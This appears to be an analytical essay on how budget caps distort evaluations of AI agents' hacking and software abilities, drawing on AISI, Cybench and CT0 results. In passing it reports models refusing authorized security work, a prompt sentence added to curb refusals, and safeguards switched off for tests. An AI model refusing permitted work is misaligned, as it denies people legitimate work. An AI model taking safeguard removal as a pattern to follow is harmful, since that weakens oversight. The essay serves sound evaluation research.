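In CTFExplorer, more money often paid for a new agent that worked from a summary, rather than a longer run by the same agent. Solved services typically needed only one or two agents. Opus 4.5 did best when each agent had $1.00 and so could work longer before handing over. This fits the researchers' view that continuity matters, although Opus 4.5 also spent the most in that setting.

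### Software tasks past the usual limit

The strongest evidence that larger budgets add little comes from software engineering, not hacking. On SWE-Bench Pro, McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget from about 16 million tokens, equivalent to the most generous published turn cap, to 30 million, and success rose by only 0.3 percentage points on average across six models. These agents had large budgets, compaction and repeated chances to submit an answer, so the small gain is harder to dismiss than CyberGym's plot.

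Even so, the raw gain depends on how far the researchers extended each budget. The last column below converts it to a gain per tenfold increase:

| Benchmark | Budget increase | Average gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 to 10 million tokens | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 to 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
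| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

SWE-Bench Pro seems to gain little from a larger budget. TerminalBench also seems to gain little, but its budget was increased by only 37%, and its curve was about nine times as steep as SWE-Bench Pro's. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems.

The gain from a larger budget also depends on the starting budget. AISI reports that raising budgets from 1 to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Larger budgets therefore did help on SWE-Bench Pro, but most of the gain came before 16 million tokens. Many published hacking tests stop far below that point, so the flat end of the SWE-Bench Pro curve doesn't justify their caps.

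### Why some tests gain more than others

AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work and recover from mistakes. In most hacking tasks, the agent runs a command, sees whether it worked, and can use the remaining budget to try another idea if it didn't. On HealthBench, a model has nothing to test its medical answers against, and all six models' scores leveled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

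CyberGym falls between these cases. Its agents have to write an input that triggers one particular flaw. They can see whether an input crashes the vulnerable version of the program, and they are told to stop when it does. They can't test it on the repaired version, which would show whether they had found the right flaw. Wang and colleagues found 759 inputs that also crashed the repaired version, so none counted as a success. If an agent stops after such a crash, as instructed, a higher step limit won't change its result.

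Telling the agent that its answer is wrong can prevent this kind of early stop. For example, an agent might submit a decoy flag at turn 40 of a possible 100. If it is told that the flag is wrong, it has 60 turns left to look for the real one. If the scaffold instead accepts the answer and ends the run, those 60 turns go unused, and a larger cap would only add more unused turns.

McFadyen and colleagues measured the value of such feedback outside hacking by comparing each agent's first answer with its best later result. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when agents were told whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when they were not. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. Feedback had no significant effect on final success on TerminalBench, where agents can already learn a lot from the output of their commands. The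 study's hacking tests always included feedback, so its contribution there is unknown. It may be modest, because an agent that never finds a possible flag gets no feedback.

Compaction keeps the context window from ending a run early, but it isn't enough to keep a model progressing. Sonnet 4.5 leveled off early on The Last Ones even with compaction and 100 million tokens. Neither AISI's joint study nor McFadyen and colleagues ran the hacking tasks without compaction, so these results don't show how much of the gain depends on it.

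Newer models also improve faster on average as the budget grows, but there is no sharp date after which large budgets start to help. Even o3 was still improving on the CTF tasks at 50 million tokens. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite, so a budget large enough for last year's model on a given task may not be large enough for this year's.

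## Deciding whether a failure shows inability or a cap set too low

Rerunning every failed attempt with a much larger budget would show how many failures came from the cap, but it could cost more than the original test. An evaluator can check the logs and transcripts first, then pay to rerun only the attempts whose cause of failure is still unclear.

### How the run ended

The easiest check is the recorded reason the run ended. If the agent gave up or used up its allowed answers with most of its budget left, the cap did not cause the failure, unless the agent could see the limit and stopped because of it. The record also lets evaluators exclude refusals and server faults, which a larger cap would not fix.

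The remaining runs are labeled as cut off, but that label shows only that the run hit the cap before it ended any other way, and it can hide another cause. If a model declines a task five times in a row and the scaffold keeps prompting it, a test with a five-turn cap records the refusal as "cap reached". Reading 10 or 20 transcripts from the cut-off group will usually reveal a common problem like this one.

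### Successes near the cap

If an agent often succeeds just before the cap, some of its other runs were probably close to succeeding when the cap stopped them. The slope at the cap measures this for a whole test, but several runs at one task are easier to interpret. For example, an agent might try a puzzle five times with a cap of 50 turns, solve it at turns 44 and 48, and hit the cap in the other three runs. The agent can evidently do the task but needs nearly all 50 turns, so a higher cap would probably have let some of the three succeed. If the two successes had come at turns 8 and 11, the three failures would more likely come from a wrong start, and a fresh run might help more than a longer one.

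Late successes can also be unrelated to the task's difficulty. An agent that can see how many turns remain may keep checking a finished answer and submit it only on the last turn. A scaffold that submits unfinished work at the cap has the same effect. In both cases, successes cluster at the cap wherever the evaluator sets it, so a second test with a cap of 100 turns would show the cluster at turn 100.

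A lack of successes late in runs is only weak evidence that failures show inability rather than a cap set too low. On The Last Ones, for example, a test capped at 10 million tokens would have recorded no complete solutions.

### The end of the transcript

Reading transcripts takes more time, and signs of progress or repetition just before the cap are only hints.

An evaluator can measure how far to trust such readings. For example, they could take 20 runs that succeeded between turns 50 and 100, and 20 that were unfinished at turn 50 and never succeeded. They would cut all 40 transcripts at turn 50 and ask readers who don't know the outcomes which agents were making progress. If the readers see progress in 14 of the successful runs and eight of the unsuccessful ones, they see it 1.75 times as often in runs that go on to succeed as in runs that don't.

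If 20% of unfinished runs normally succeed when continued, a run judged to be making progress has about a 30% chance of success, and one judged not to be has about an 11% chance. Evaluators can use these judgments to choose which runs to continue, but not as a substitute for continuing them.

### Successes by other agents

If another agent has solved the task within the same cap, the task works and the cap is high enough for at least one route to the solution. The failing model may still have the necessary skill but need twice as many turns to do the same work.

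The other agent's success counts only if it worked under similar rules. Kassianik and colleagues allowed three submissions per task in their Cybench runs and accepted any answer that contained the flag, regardless of capitalization. An agent that succeeded on its third try might have failed a test that allowed one exact answer.

If no agent has ever solved the task, it may be broken. To guard against this, Zhang and colleagues wrote a solution script for each Cybench task. They ran the scripts automatically, along with a probe that checks whether each task's server responds. A working script proves that the task can be solved, but not that an agent can solve it in 15 turns.

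In the 2024 Cybench tests, no agent working without hints solved a task that had taken the first human team more than 11 minutes. Those results alone couldn't show whether the models lacked the ability or the 15-turn cap stopped them too early. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that the top Cybench score rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. But evaluators changed models, budgets and scaffolds over that period, so the rise doesn't show how many of the 2024 failures the cap caused.

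### The fewest tokens a task needs

For a task that no agent has solved, its length gives a rough idea of whether the cap was feasible, because the fewest tokens any agent needs grow with the time a skilled person takes. AISI found this on its CTF tasks and also on 211 software engineering tasks from METR, which 20 models had attempted. In both sets, the minimum follows a power law:

*F*(*h*) = *a* · *h*^*b*,

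where *h* is the time a skilled person needs in hours, *a* is the minimum for a one-hour task, and *b* is roughly 0.7 to 1.0. Doubling the length of a task therefore multiplies the minimum by 1.6 to 2, and a task ten times as long needs 5 to 10 times as many tokens.

AISI's round figures for one-minute and one-hour tasks fit this formula only loosely. The two figures differ by a factor of about a thousand, but even an exponent of 1.0 gives a factor of only 60. An evaluator should therefore estimate *a* from solved tasks in the same test.

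If one-hour tasks in some test need at least 1 million tokens, eight-hour tasks need at least 4.3 to 8 million. Failing an eight-hour task under a cap of 2.5 million tokens then reveals almost nothing about a model's ability, because no known agent succeeds with so few. Failing under a cap above the minimum doesn't prove inability either, because the minimum comes from the successful run that used the fewest tokens, by any model, and a typical run needs more.

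The estimate also falls over time, because it is a minimum that each new model or extra run can lower but never raise. Newer models use fewer tokens. If the minimum fell by 75%, as output tokens per success did on AISI's CTF tasks, an eight-hour task would need only 1.1 to 2 million tokens, and the 2.5-million-token cap would no longer rule out success. An evaluator who still used the old estimate would blame the cap for failures that may show inability.

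### Resuming a run or starting again

Giving the agent more budget is the most conclusive check, but it also uses the most resources. The evaluator can continue the original run from its saved state or start a new run with a larger cap.

If a resumed run succeeds, the cap caused the original failure. To resume a run, the evaluator must have saved the transcript, the files and the state of any programs still running. The scaffold should add nothing to the transcript when the run resumes, because a message announcing extra time might prompt the agent to try something new.

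If a resumed run fails, the agent may need more steps, tokens or time than the new cap allows. Resuming a group of runs is more informative. If 30 randomly chosen cut-off runs are resumed and none succeeds, it's unlikely that more than about 10% of such runs would have succeeded under the new cap. But a resumed run starts with every earlier mistake, and an agent stuck in a loop will probably keep looping.

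A new run avoids inherited mistakes, but it also gives the agent a second chance, and agents often succeed on one try and fail on the next with the same budget. Anthropic gave its models 50 trials on each of 18 known Firefox flaws. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in all 50 trials on seven of them. It failed at least once on each of the other 11, and a single failed trial could not have shown whether its success rate on that flaw was 0% or 98%.

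Rerunning only the failures with a higher cap can overstate the cap's effect, because the model may solve some of those tasks on a second try anyway. Say a model has failed 20 tasks and has a 20% chance of solving each on a fresh try with the original cap. Rerunning all 20 with that cap would produce four successes on average. If the evaluator raises the cap and the model solves seven, only about three of those successes are due to the larger cap. Even that estimate is uncertain, because the model would solve seven or more about 9% of the time if the larger cap made no difference.

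The usual remedy is to rerun the failed tasks with the original cap as well, as a control. One rerun of each task is too few, because the control could produce anywhere from one to seven successes by chance. With five runs per task at each cap, the same success rates would give about 20 successes in 100 runs under the old cap and 35 under the new one, and chance would seldom produce a gap that large.

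If the agents can't see the cap and the scaffold doesn't adjust to it, the new runs contain their own control. The evaluator can check how many tokens each of the seven successful runs had used when it reached the goal, because any run that succeeded within the old budget would have succeeded without the increase.

The extra budget could instead go to repeated tries, since five runs at the old cap use no more tokens than one run at five times the cap. In the example, five tries would give each task a 67% chance of being solved (1 − 0.8⁵), or about 13 of the 20 tasks on average, while one long run solved seven. The model's unreliability would then be a bigger problem on these tasks than the low cap.

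*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares longer runs with repeated short ones for four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It rates solutions on the chess Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means winning ten times as often as losing. Taking the best of ten times as many independent tries gains exactly 400 points. The agents kept finding better solutions as their budgets grew, but the gain from each tenfold increase peaked and then declined. If that trend continues, very long runs have no lasting advantage over repeated short ones. A control with repeated tries is therefore especially important when the new cap is very large.

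### Lyptus Research's rerun

In 2026 the AI safety group Lyptus Research tested how much a larger budget changed its estimate of one model's hacking ability. Clark (2026) quotes the group's report, *Offensive Cybersecurity Time Horizons*, in *Import AI 452*. The group's benchmarks included Cybench, InterCode-CTF and CyberGym, and ten security professionals helped calibrate how long the tasks take people. The group then calculated each model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours.

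That figure was measured with a budget of 2 million tokens per task. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the horizon rose to 10.5 hours with 10 million tokens. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned online summary of the research, describes the 10-million-token test as a rerun of the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed.

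If each rerun started afresh and a success replaced the earlier failure, the model got a second try at each task it had failed. The 10.5 hours would then reflect both the larger budget and the extra try.

The second effect could be large. A model that solves a task with probability *p* succeeds at least once in two independent tries with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)², which reaches 50% when *p* is about 29%. Even with no increase in budget, allowing two tries would therefore move the 50% horizon to the length of task that the model originally solved 29% of the time. How much longer those tasks are depends on how quickly success falls with length.

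Studies of time horizons usually fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near 100% for short tasks to near 0% for long ones. If the model's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, the curve is

*p* = 1 / (1 + *h*/3.1),

where *h* is the length of the task in hours. It falls to 29% at about 7.5 hours. A second try with the same 2 million tokens could thus have raised the horizon from 3.1 to 7.5 hours, leaving only the last three hours of the rise for the larger budget to explain.

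This is close to the most that a second try could add with a curve of that shape. The calculation treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard, but GPT-5.3 Codex would probably fail some of the failed tasks every time. A second try would also add less if the curve were steeper. If Lyptus resumed the original runs instead of starting new ones, the entire rise would come from the larger budget.

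AISI's results make it likely that the extra 8 million tokens helped, but the 10.5-hour figure alone doesn't show how much. The logs could show this. Any rerun that succeeded after using more than 2 million tokens would have failed under the old cap, while any that succeeded earlier benefited from a second attempt rather than the higher cap.

Lyptus's original result also shows why a minimum-token estimate may not carry over from one test to another. The Last Ones takes an expert about 20 hours and needed at least 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per hour of human work. At that rate, a task that takes an expert 3.1 hours would need about 4.7 million tokens, but GPT-5.3 Codex solved about half the tasks of that length with 2 million.

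### A test with five turns per question

A low score in a published test can have several causes besides the cap. *CT0* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) compares security models from the author's company, Alias Robotics, with models from other companies. The test splits Cybench's 40 challenges into 171 subtasks, each with a known answer, such as the name of the file that contains a weakness. An agent gets one attempt at each subtask, with at most five turns. The scaffold then reveals the answer and moves on to the next subtask. A challenge has 4.3 subtasks on average, so the limit averages about 21 turns per challenge.

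| Model | Subtasks solved, out of 171 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| alias3-max (Alias Robotics, 800 billion parameters) | 96 | 56.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 93 | 54.4% |
| alias3-mini (Alias Robotics, 30 billion parameters) | 70 | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50 | 29.2% |
| alias3-micro (Alias Robotics, 4 billion parameters) | 36 | 21.1% |
| Kolibri-1 (78 billion parameters) | 9 | 5.3% |

Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges the small budget and presents each score as a reproducible minimum. The company had previously tested whole challenges with much higher limits, but the strongest models solved over 80% of them, so the scores no longer distinguished between those models.

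The paper's audit of Kolibri-1's transcripts found that the model left 117 subtasks unanswered after five turns and gave 50 wrong answers. That leaves four correct answers rather than the published nine, because the audit's figures come from the scaffold's original method of reading answers, while the published figure comes from a revised method applied to the same transcripts.

The original scaffold treats the word "Answer:" as a final submission and ends the subtask. Kolibri-1 often wrote "answer:" while describing what it was doing, which accounts for 41 of its 50 wrong answers. In 27 cases the subtask ended on the first turn, before the agent had run any commands. Rescoring can find a correct answer that the scaffold missed, but it can't show what the agent would have done with the four turns it lost. To find that out, the evaluator would have to fix the scaffold and run those subtasks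 again.

A larger cap might change the results of the 117 unanswered subtasks. If all of them had succeeded, Kolibri-1's score under the original method would have been 71% instead of 2%. The audit attributes the low score partly to exploration that did not converge, and reports that 22% of commands exactly repeated the one before. Two different patterns could produce that average. If an agent issues the same command five times, four of the five (80%) are repeats, so the agent could have been completely stuck in just over a quarter of the subtasks and never repeated itself in the rest. It could also have repeated one command in nearly every subtask and otherwise kept trying new things. More turns would probably help more in the second case. Counting the repeats in each subtask would distinguish the two patterns.

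To test the cap directly, the evaluator would save each unanswered subtask after the fifth turn and continue from there for perhaps 15 more turns. The evaluator has to save it before the scaffold reveals the answer.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored below a model with only 30 billion parameters, and the five-turn limit is unlikely to be the whole reason. Since alias3-max solved 96 subtasks and Opus 5.5 solved 50, at least 46 of the subtasks that Opus 5.5 failed were solvable in five turns.

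Older models also did better under the same limit. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues gave agents five turns per subtask, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 43.9%, nearly 15 points more than Opus 5.5. The comparison is rough because Zhang averaged the scores of whole challenges, while Mayoral-Vilches counts all subtasks equally. But Zhang's agents also had far less room for input, which should have made the test harder. Opus 5.5 may have spent its first turns gathering information, as an agent built for long runs might, and the cap would then have hurt it more than older models. If it didn't, something other than the cap probably explains its lower score.

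Refusals are a strong candidate. Mayoral-Vilches reports that frontier models have stopped in the middle of authorized security work and cited their usage policies, and Claude Fable 5 refused every Cybench run in Kassianik and colleagues' test. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues met refusals in early trials and added a sentence to the prompt explaining that the agent was part of a security assessment. After that, only Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused. For Opus 5.5, an evaluator could count refusals with Mayoral-Vilches's refusal detector, which was right 96.5% of the time in the paper's own test. At that rate it would mislabel about six of 171 responses, few enough to correct by hand.

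The missing environments explain little of the gap between Opus 5.5 and alias3-mini. Opus 5.5 ran in 38 of the 40 challenge environments, and two average challenges contain about nine subtasks in total. Even if it had solved all nine, it would have scored about 35%, below alias3-mini's 40.9%.

The test also turned off extended reasoning. In an appendix comparison that left out Opus 5.5, turning it on gave alias3-max one more correct subtask and Mistral Large 4 none. Both settings kept the five-turn limit, so the comparison doesn't show what reasoning would add if an agent had more turns to act on it. alias3-max also completed 17 full challenges with reasoning and 13 without, but with one run of each, the difference could be chance.

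In the company's earlier tests, described in another appendix, agents had three attempts at each of 33 whole challenges, with up to 300 interactions per attempt. The company's alias3 model solved 28 challenges and GPT-5.5 solved 27. These results confirm that agents can solve most of Cybench under looser limits. They don't isolate the effect of the cap, because the earlier tests also allowed more attempts and gave no subtask hints.

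| Possible cause of a low score | Check |
|---|---|
| Five-turn cap | Continue unanswered subtasks from the saved state for 15 more turns |
| Refusals | Count them, then rerun those subtasks with access approved for security testing |
| Answer parsing | Accept answers only through a separate submission command, then rerun |
| Missing environments | Compare all models on the 38 environments that Opus 5.5 ran in |
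| Extended reasoning turned off | Run Opus 5.5 with reasoning on, at both five and 20 turns |
| Lack of ability | Look at the failures that remain after the other checks |

The order of these checks matters because a longer run is wasted if the model refuses to work or the scaffold misreads its answer. Until someone makes these checks, the 29.2% measures only how Opus 5.5 performed in this setup and is not evidence that the model is worse at hacking than alias3-mini.

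### Reaching a verdict

A finding of inability applies only to the model and setup tested. The AI Security Institute notes that its simple scaffold and its cap of 2.5 million tokens both lower success rates in its time-horizon tests.

In the table below, "larger cap" means at least several times the original, and the reruns use the same model and scaffold.

| Evidence | Verdict | Next step |
|---|---|---|
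| The model refused, or a safeguard blocked it | Cannot tell: the run did not test ability | Rerun with approved access |
| A server failed, an environment was missing or the scaffold misread an answer | Cannot tell: the test was faulty | Fix the fault and rerun |
| The agent gave up or used all its answers with plenty of budget left | The cap was not the cause | Prompt the agent to continue, or try another scaffold |
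| The cap stopped the run, and the resumed run succeeded | The cap was too low | Resume other cut-off runs |
| The cap stopped the run, and fresh runs at the same cap sometimes succeed | The model is able but unreliable | Report the success rate over many runs |
| Fresh runs with a larger cap clearly beat a control at the old cap | The cap was too low for some tasks | Find the tasks that gained |
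| The larger cap did slightly better than the control in a few runs | Cannot tell | Add runs at both caps |
| The cap stopped the run, and nobody has rerun it | Cannot tell, whether the transcript shows progress or a loop | Resume a random sample of cut-off runs |
| No agent has solved the task, and the cap is below the estimated minimum | Cannot tell: the cap was probably too low for any agent | Raise the cap above the minimum |
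| No agent has solved the task, even with a larger cap | Cannot tell: the task may be broken or need a still larger budget | Run the solution script, then raise the cap again |
| Many resumed and fresh runs failed with a larger cap, and other agents solve the task within the old one | The model is probably unable to do the task in this setup | Try a better scaffold before drawing a wider conclusion |

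## Comparing models and tracking progress under a cap

Evaluators often give every model the same cap so they can compare scores. But models differ in how many tokens they need and how much they gain from a long run, so the same cap can lower one model's score more than another's. The cap can therefore change which model ranks first and how fast hacking ability appears to grow.

### Why the same cap affects models differently

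Suppose one agent needs 1 million tokens for each hour a task would take a skilled person, and another needs 2 million. Both always succeed if they have enough tokens. Under a cap of 2.5 million tokens, the first can solve tasks of up to 2.5 hours, and the second up to 1.25 hours.

On a test of one-hour tasks, both agents score 100%. On two-hour tasks, the first scores 100% and the second scores zero. On eight-hour tasks, both score zero. With a cap of 20 million tokens, both would solve everything. The apparent gap therefore depends on task length as well as the cap. As AISI points out, a fixed budget runs out on the longest tasks first, while shorter tasks still get a full attempt.

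Some agents find most of their solutions early in a long run, while others keep finding more. AISI cites MirrorCode, a test from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. A recent model used up to 1 billion tokens to make progress on it that earlier models could not. A cap of 10 million tokens would have stopped a 1-billion-token run after 1% of its tokens.

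These differences can make two success curves cross. In the invented example below, model A quickly recognizes familiar weaknesses but rarely recovers from a wrong start. Model B explores for longer and recovers well.

| Tokens per run | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 38% | 20% |
| 2.5 million | 45% | 32% |
| 10 million | 50% | 50% |
| 50 million | 52% | 70% |

With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, model A would lead by 13 points, but with 50 million, model B would lead by 18. Both rankings are correct for their budgets. A model is better regardless of the cap only if its curve is higher at every budget, and even then only within the range tested. Curves that cross like this may have contributed to Claude Opus 5.5's low rank in the test with five turns per question.

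An apparent crossing can also be noise. If the test had 71 tasks and one run per task, the standard error of each gap would be about 8 points. Model A's 13-point lead could then easily be chance, and model B's 18-point lead would be a little over two standard errors. Comparing the models task by task usually reduces this noise, because both face the same easy and hard tasks.

Even when curves don't cross, the size of the gap between models may depend on the cap. The AI Security Institute compared open and closed models on 70 of its hacking tasks, with five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest models released four months before it. That four-month lag applies to 2.5 million tokens, and it would be longer at 50 million if GLM-5.2 gains less from the larger budget than those two models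 do, or shorter if it gains more.

Help Net Security quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who predicted that open models would probably match the hacking ability of OpenAI's Astra models during 2027. He based this on an AISI estimate of a four-to-six-month lag.

### How evaluators fit a time horizon

To calculate a time horizon, the evaluator first gives each task a human completion time. AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others. The evaluator then measures how often the model solves each task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

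*p*(*h*) = 1 / (1 + (*h*/*H*)^*k*).

Here *h* is how long the task takes a human and *p*(*h*) is the model's chance of success. *H* is the 50% horizon, the task length at which *p* is one half. The exponent *k* controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve for GPT-5.3 Codex in the discussion of Lyptus's rerun had *H* = 3.1 hours and *k* = 1.

AISI mostly reports the 80% horizon. Setting *p* to 0.8 makes (*h*/*H*)^*k* equal to one quarter, so

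*H*₈₀ = *H* / 4^(1/*k*).

With *k* = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and with *k* = 2 it is half.

A result is incomplete without its budget. For example, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take experts 16 minutes, if those tasks resemble the ones in AISI's suite.

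A cap lowers the horizon because it removes more successes from long tasks than from short ones. The table below shows a hypothetical model's success rates with and without a tight cap.

| Task length for a human | Success with 50 million tokens | Success with 2.5 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 97% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 89% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 67% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 6% |

The 50-million-token results fit a curve with *H* = 8 hours and *k* = 1, which gives an 80% horizon of 2 hours. The 2.5-million-token results closely fit *H* = 2 hours and *k* = 2, which gives an 80% horizon of 1 hour. The cap cuts the 50% horizon to a quarter but only halves the 80% horizon, which depends on shorter tasks. It also makes the curve steeper. Most of the drop on tasks of more than an hour or two comes from the budget, but someone who saw only the last column might conclude that the model's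 skill falls sharply at that length.

AISI found a larger effect in its own tests. One recent model's 80% horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. The estimate for the frontier as a whole rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

The budget grew 20-fold, and these horizons grew six- or sevenfold. If a lack of tokens were the only obstacle, and token needs followed AISI's power law, the horizons would have grown 20- to 72-fold. The smaller rise suggests that the models also fail for reasons that more tokens don't fix.

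The 14-hour figure is the least certain of the four. When AISI described the suite, its longest task took 12 hours and only six tasks took eight hours or more. A model with an 80% chance of solving each of those six would solve all of them about 26% of the time, so even a perfect score on them is weak evidence that the model is more than 80% reliable on long tasks.

### How a cap changes the rate of progress

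AISI also uses horizons to estimate how fast hacking ability is growing. It fits an exponential curve to the leading models' horizons against their release dates, which gives a doubling time. In November 2025 AISI estimated the doubling time at 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, with the cap at 2.5 million tokens.

A cap shortens newer models' horizons by a larger factor than older models', because newer models gain more from larger budgets. This lengthens the measured doubling time, whereas shortening every model's horizon by the same factor would only lower the trend. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

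An example with one invented model shows how this can happen. The frontier figures below are AISI's, and the year-old model is hypothetical.

| | With 2.5 million tokens | With 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon of a year-old model | 20 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Horizon at the current frontier | 2 hours | 14 hours |
| Growth in one year | 6 times | 17 times |
| Doubling time | 4.6 months | 2.9 months |

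The larger budget multiplies the older model's horizon by 2.5 and the frontier horizon by 7. On a logarithmic scale, the trend in the second column is about 57% steeper, close to AISI's figure. A government would expect a sixfold rise over the next year if it planned around the first column, and a 17-fold rise if it used the second.

The choice of budget seems to affect the trend more than the choice of models does. When AISI left out any single model from its February trend, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. A trend 60% steeper would shorten it to about 2.9 months. The comparison is rough because AISI measured the 60% difference on more recent models.

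AISI notes that its estimates are close to the 4.2-month doubling time it derived from METR's results on software tasks. This agreement supports the general finding of rapid growth. It is weaker evidence that 2.5 million tokens are enough to measure the rate, because a cap could slow both measured trends in the same way.

Growth measured under a tight cap also reflects models finishing tasks with fewer tokens. If a new model has the same skills as the old one but needs half the tokens, AISI's power law implies that the longest task it can finish within the cap becomes 2 to 2.7 times as long.

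If all recent progress were of this kind, older models would catch up when given more tokens, and the trend would be flatter at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI found that it was steeper, so newer models must be solving tasks that older ones fail even with 20 times the budget.

### AISI's case for a cap of 2.5 million tokens

AISI kept this low limit for two reasons.

A horizon from early 2025 can be compared with one from 2026 only if both models had the same token budget. Raising the cap only for new models would mix their progress with the effect of the extra tokens. AISI could rerun the old models at the new cap, but that costs money, and companies eventually withdraw old models.

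AISI's other reason is that without the cap, success rates are so high that it can't calculate a horizon. Fitting the logistic curve requires some failures on long tasks to show where success starts to fall. If a model solves every task up to 12 hours long, a horizon of 20 hours fits the results about as well as one of 200 hours.

AISI's later estimates at 50 million tokens come from a "penalised" fit, which discourages extreme curves and so gives a finite horizon even when there are few failures. The result depends partly on the strength of the penalty, which is another reason to treat the 14-hour figure as approximate.

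Even under the tight cap, the strongest models no longer fail often enough for their horizons to be estimated precisely. Claude Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap. For both models, the upper end of the estimated horizon was very uncertain.

These scores can be consistent with a frontier horizon of about 2 hours at the same cap, because the horizon is fitted to every task in the suite. A model that solves the six longest tasks but fails several of the one- and two-hour tasks can still have an 80% horizon well below eight hours. The scores also show that human time predicts token use only loosely, because these models finished day-long tasks with a token budget that corresponds to about an hour of human work under AISI's rule of thumb.

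Longer and harder tasks, which AISI has been building as new cyber ranges, are a better solution than lowering the cap to 500,000 tokens. A lower cap would make models fail some tasks again, but the test would increasingly measure how few tokens a model needs rather than which tasks it can do.

The ranges can already separate models that look almost identical in the capped suite. With budgets of up to 100 million tokens, the newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Two equally capable models would show a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, the first completions by any model, which is stronger evidence of a difference.

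A tight cap is a fair way to compare models when the question is about small budgets. At the price per token of AISI's most expensive 50-million-token runs, 2.5 million tokens cost about $3. A ranking at that budget is relevant to an attacker who spends little on each of thousands of targets and moves on from any that resist. A tight cap is also fair when both models' curves have flattened before the cap and few of their runs reach it, because a larger budget would then change the results little.

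The same cap is misleading when someone treats the score as the most a model can do, or uses the trend to predict what well-funded attackers will be able to do. It also becomes less relevant as tokens get cheaper, because 2.5 million of them represent an attacker with an ever smaller budget. AISI's long-running series at 2.5 million tokens is still useful for continuity, but it can't stand alone as a measure of progress because the gains at 50 million are unequal.

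### Equal success at different speeds on Zero Energy

Results from Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, show that time limits can distort comparisons in the same way. AISI spent five months building the range with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. An agent starts with a network connection but no login, and has to gain administrative control of the research systems. It receives no guidance beyond that goal.

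AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every run they completed.

The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, as Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports. The median times, 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 for GPT-6 Astra, are enough to work out roughly what a 24-hour limit would have done:

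| Model | Actual successes | Successes with a 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 6 to 12 of 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | At most 5 of 11 |

Under the limit, GPT-6.2 Astra would have scored between 50% and 100%, and GPT-6 Astra at most 45%. A reader would probably have taken this for a gap in ability, although both models could do the whole task.

A cost limit of $300 would also have stopped at least six of GPT-6 Astra's runs, since their median cost was $429. The median costs and times work out to about $10 or $11 an hour for both models, so a cost limit here is almost equivalent to a time limit.

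The difference in speed is still worth reporting, because a security team has less time to notice an intrusion that takes 15 hours than one that takes 43. But no defenders were watching Zero Energy, so speed didn't affect success. An evaluator who believes defenders would expel an intruder within a day could reasonably publish the 24-hour score, as long as the report calls it success within 24 hours.

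Equal scores on this range don't prove equal ability either. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, but its true success rate could be as low as about 78%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs, and its true rate could be as low as 76%. Because both models solved the range every time, the results also can't show which one would do better on a harder network.

### What GPT-5.6 Sol's failures can show

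Both Astra models solved Zero Energy, so a broken task is unlikely to explain why the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Refusals are also a less likely explanation, because AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. Sol clearly did worse than the Astra models in this test.

We would need to know Sol's budget and how its runs ended to tell whether it lacked the ability or was only slow. Help Net Security and Mathur report the failures but give neither detail.

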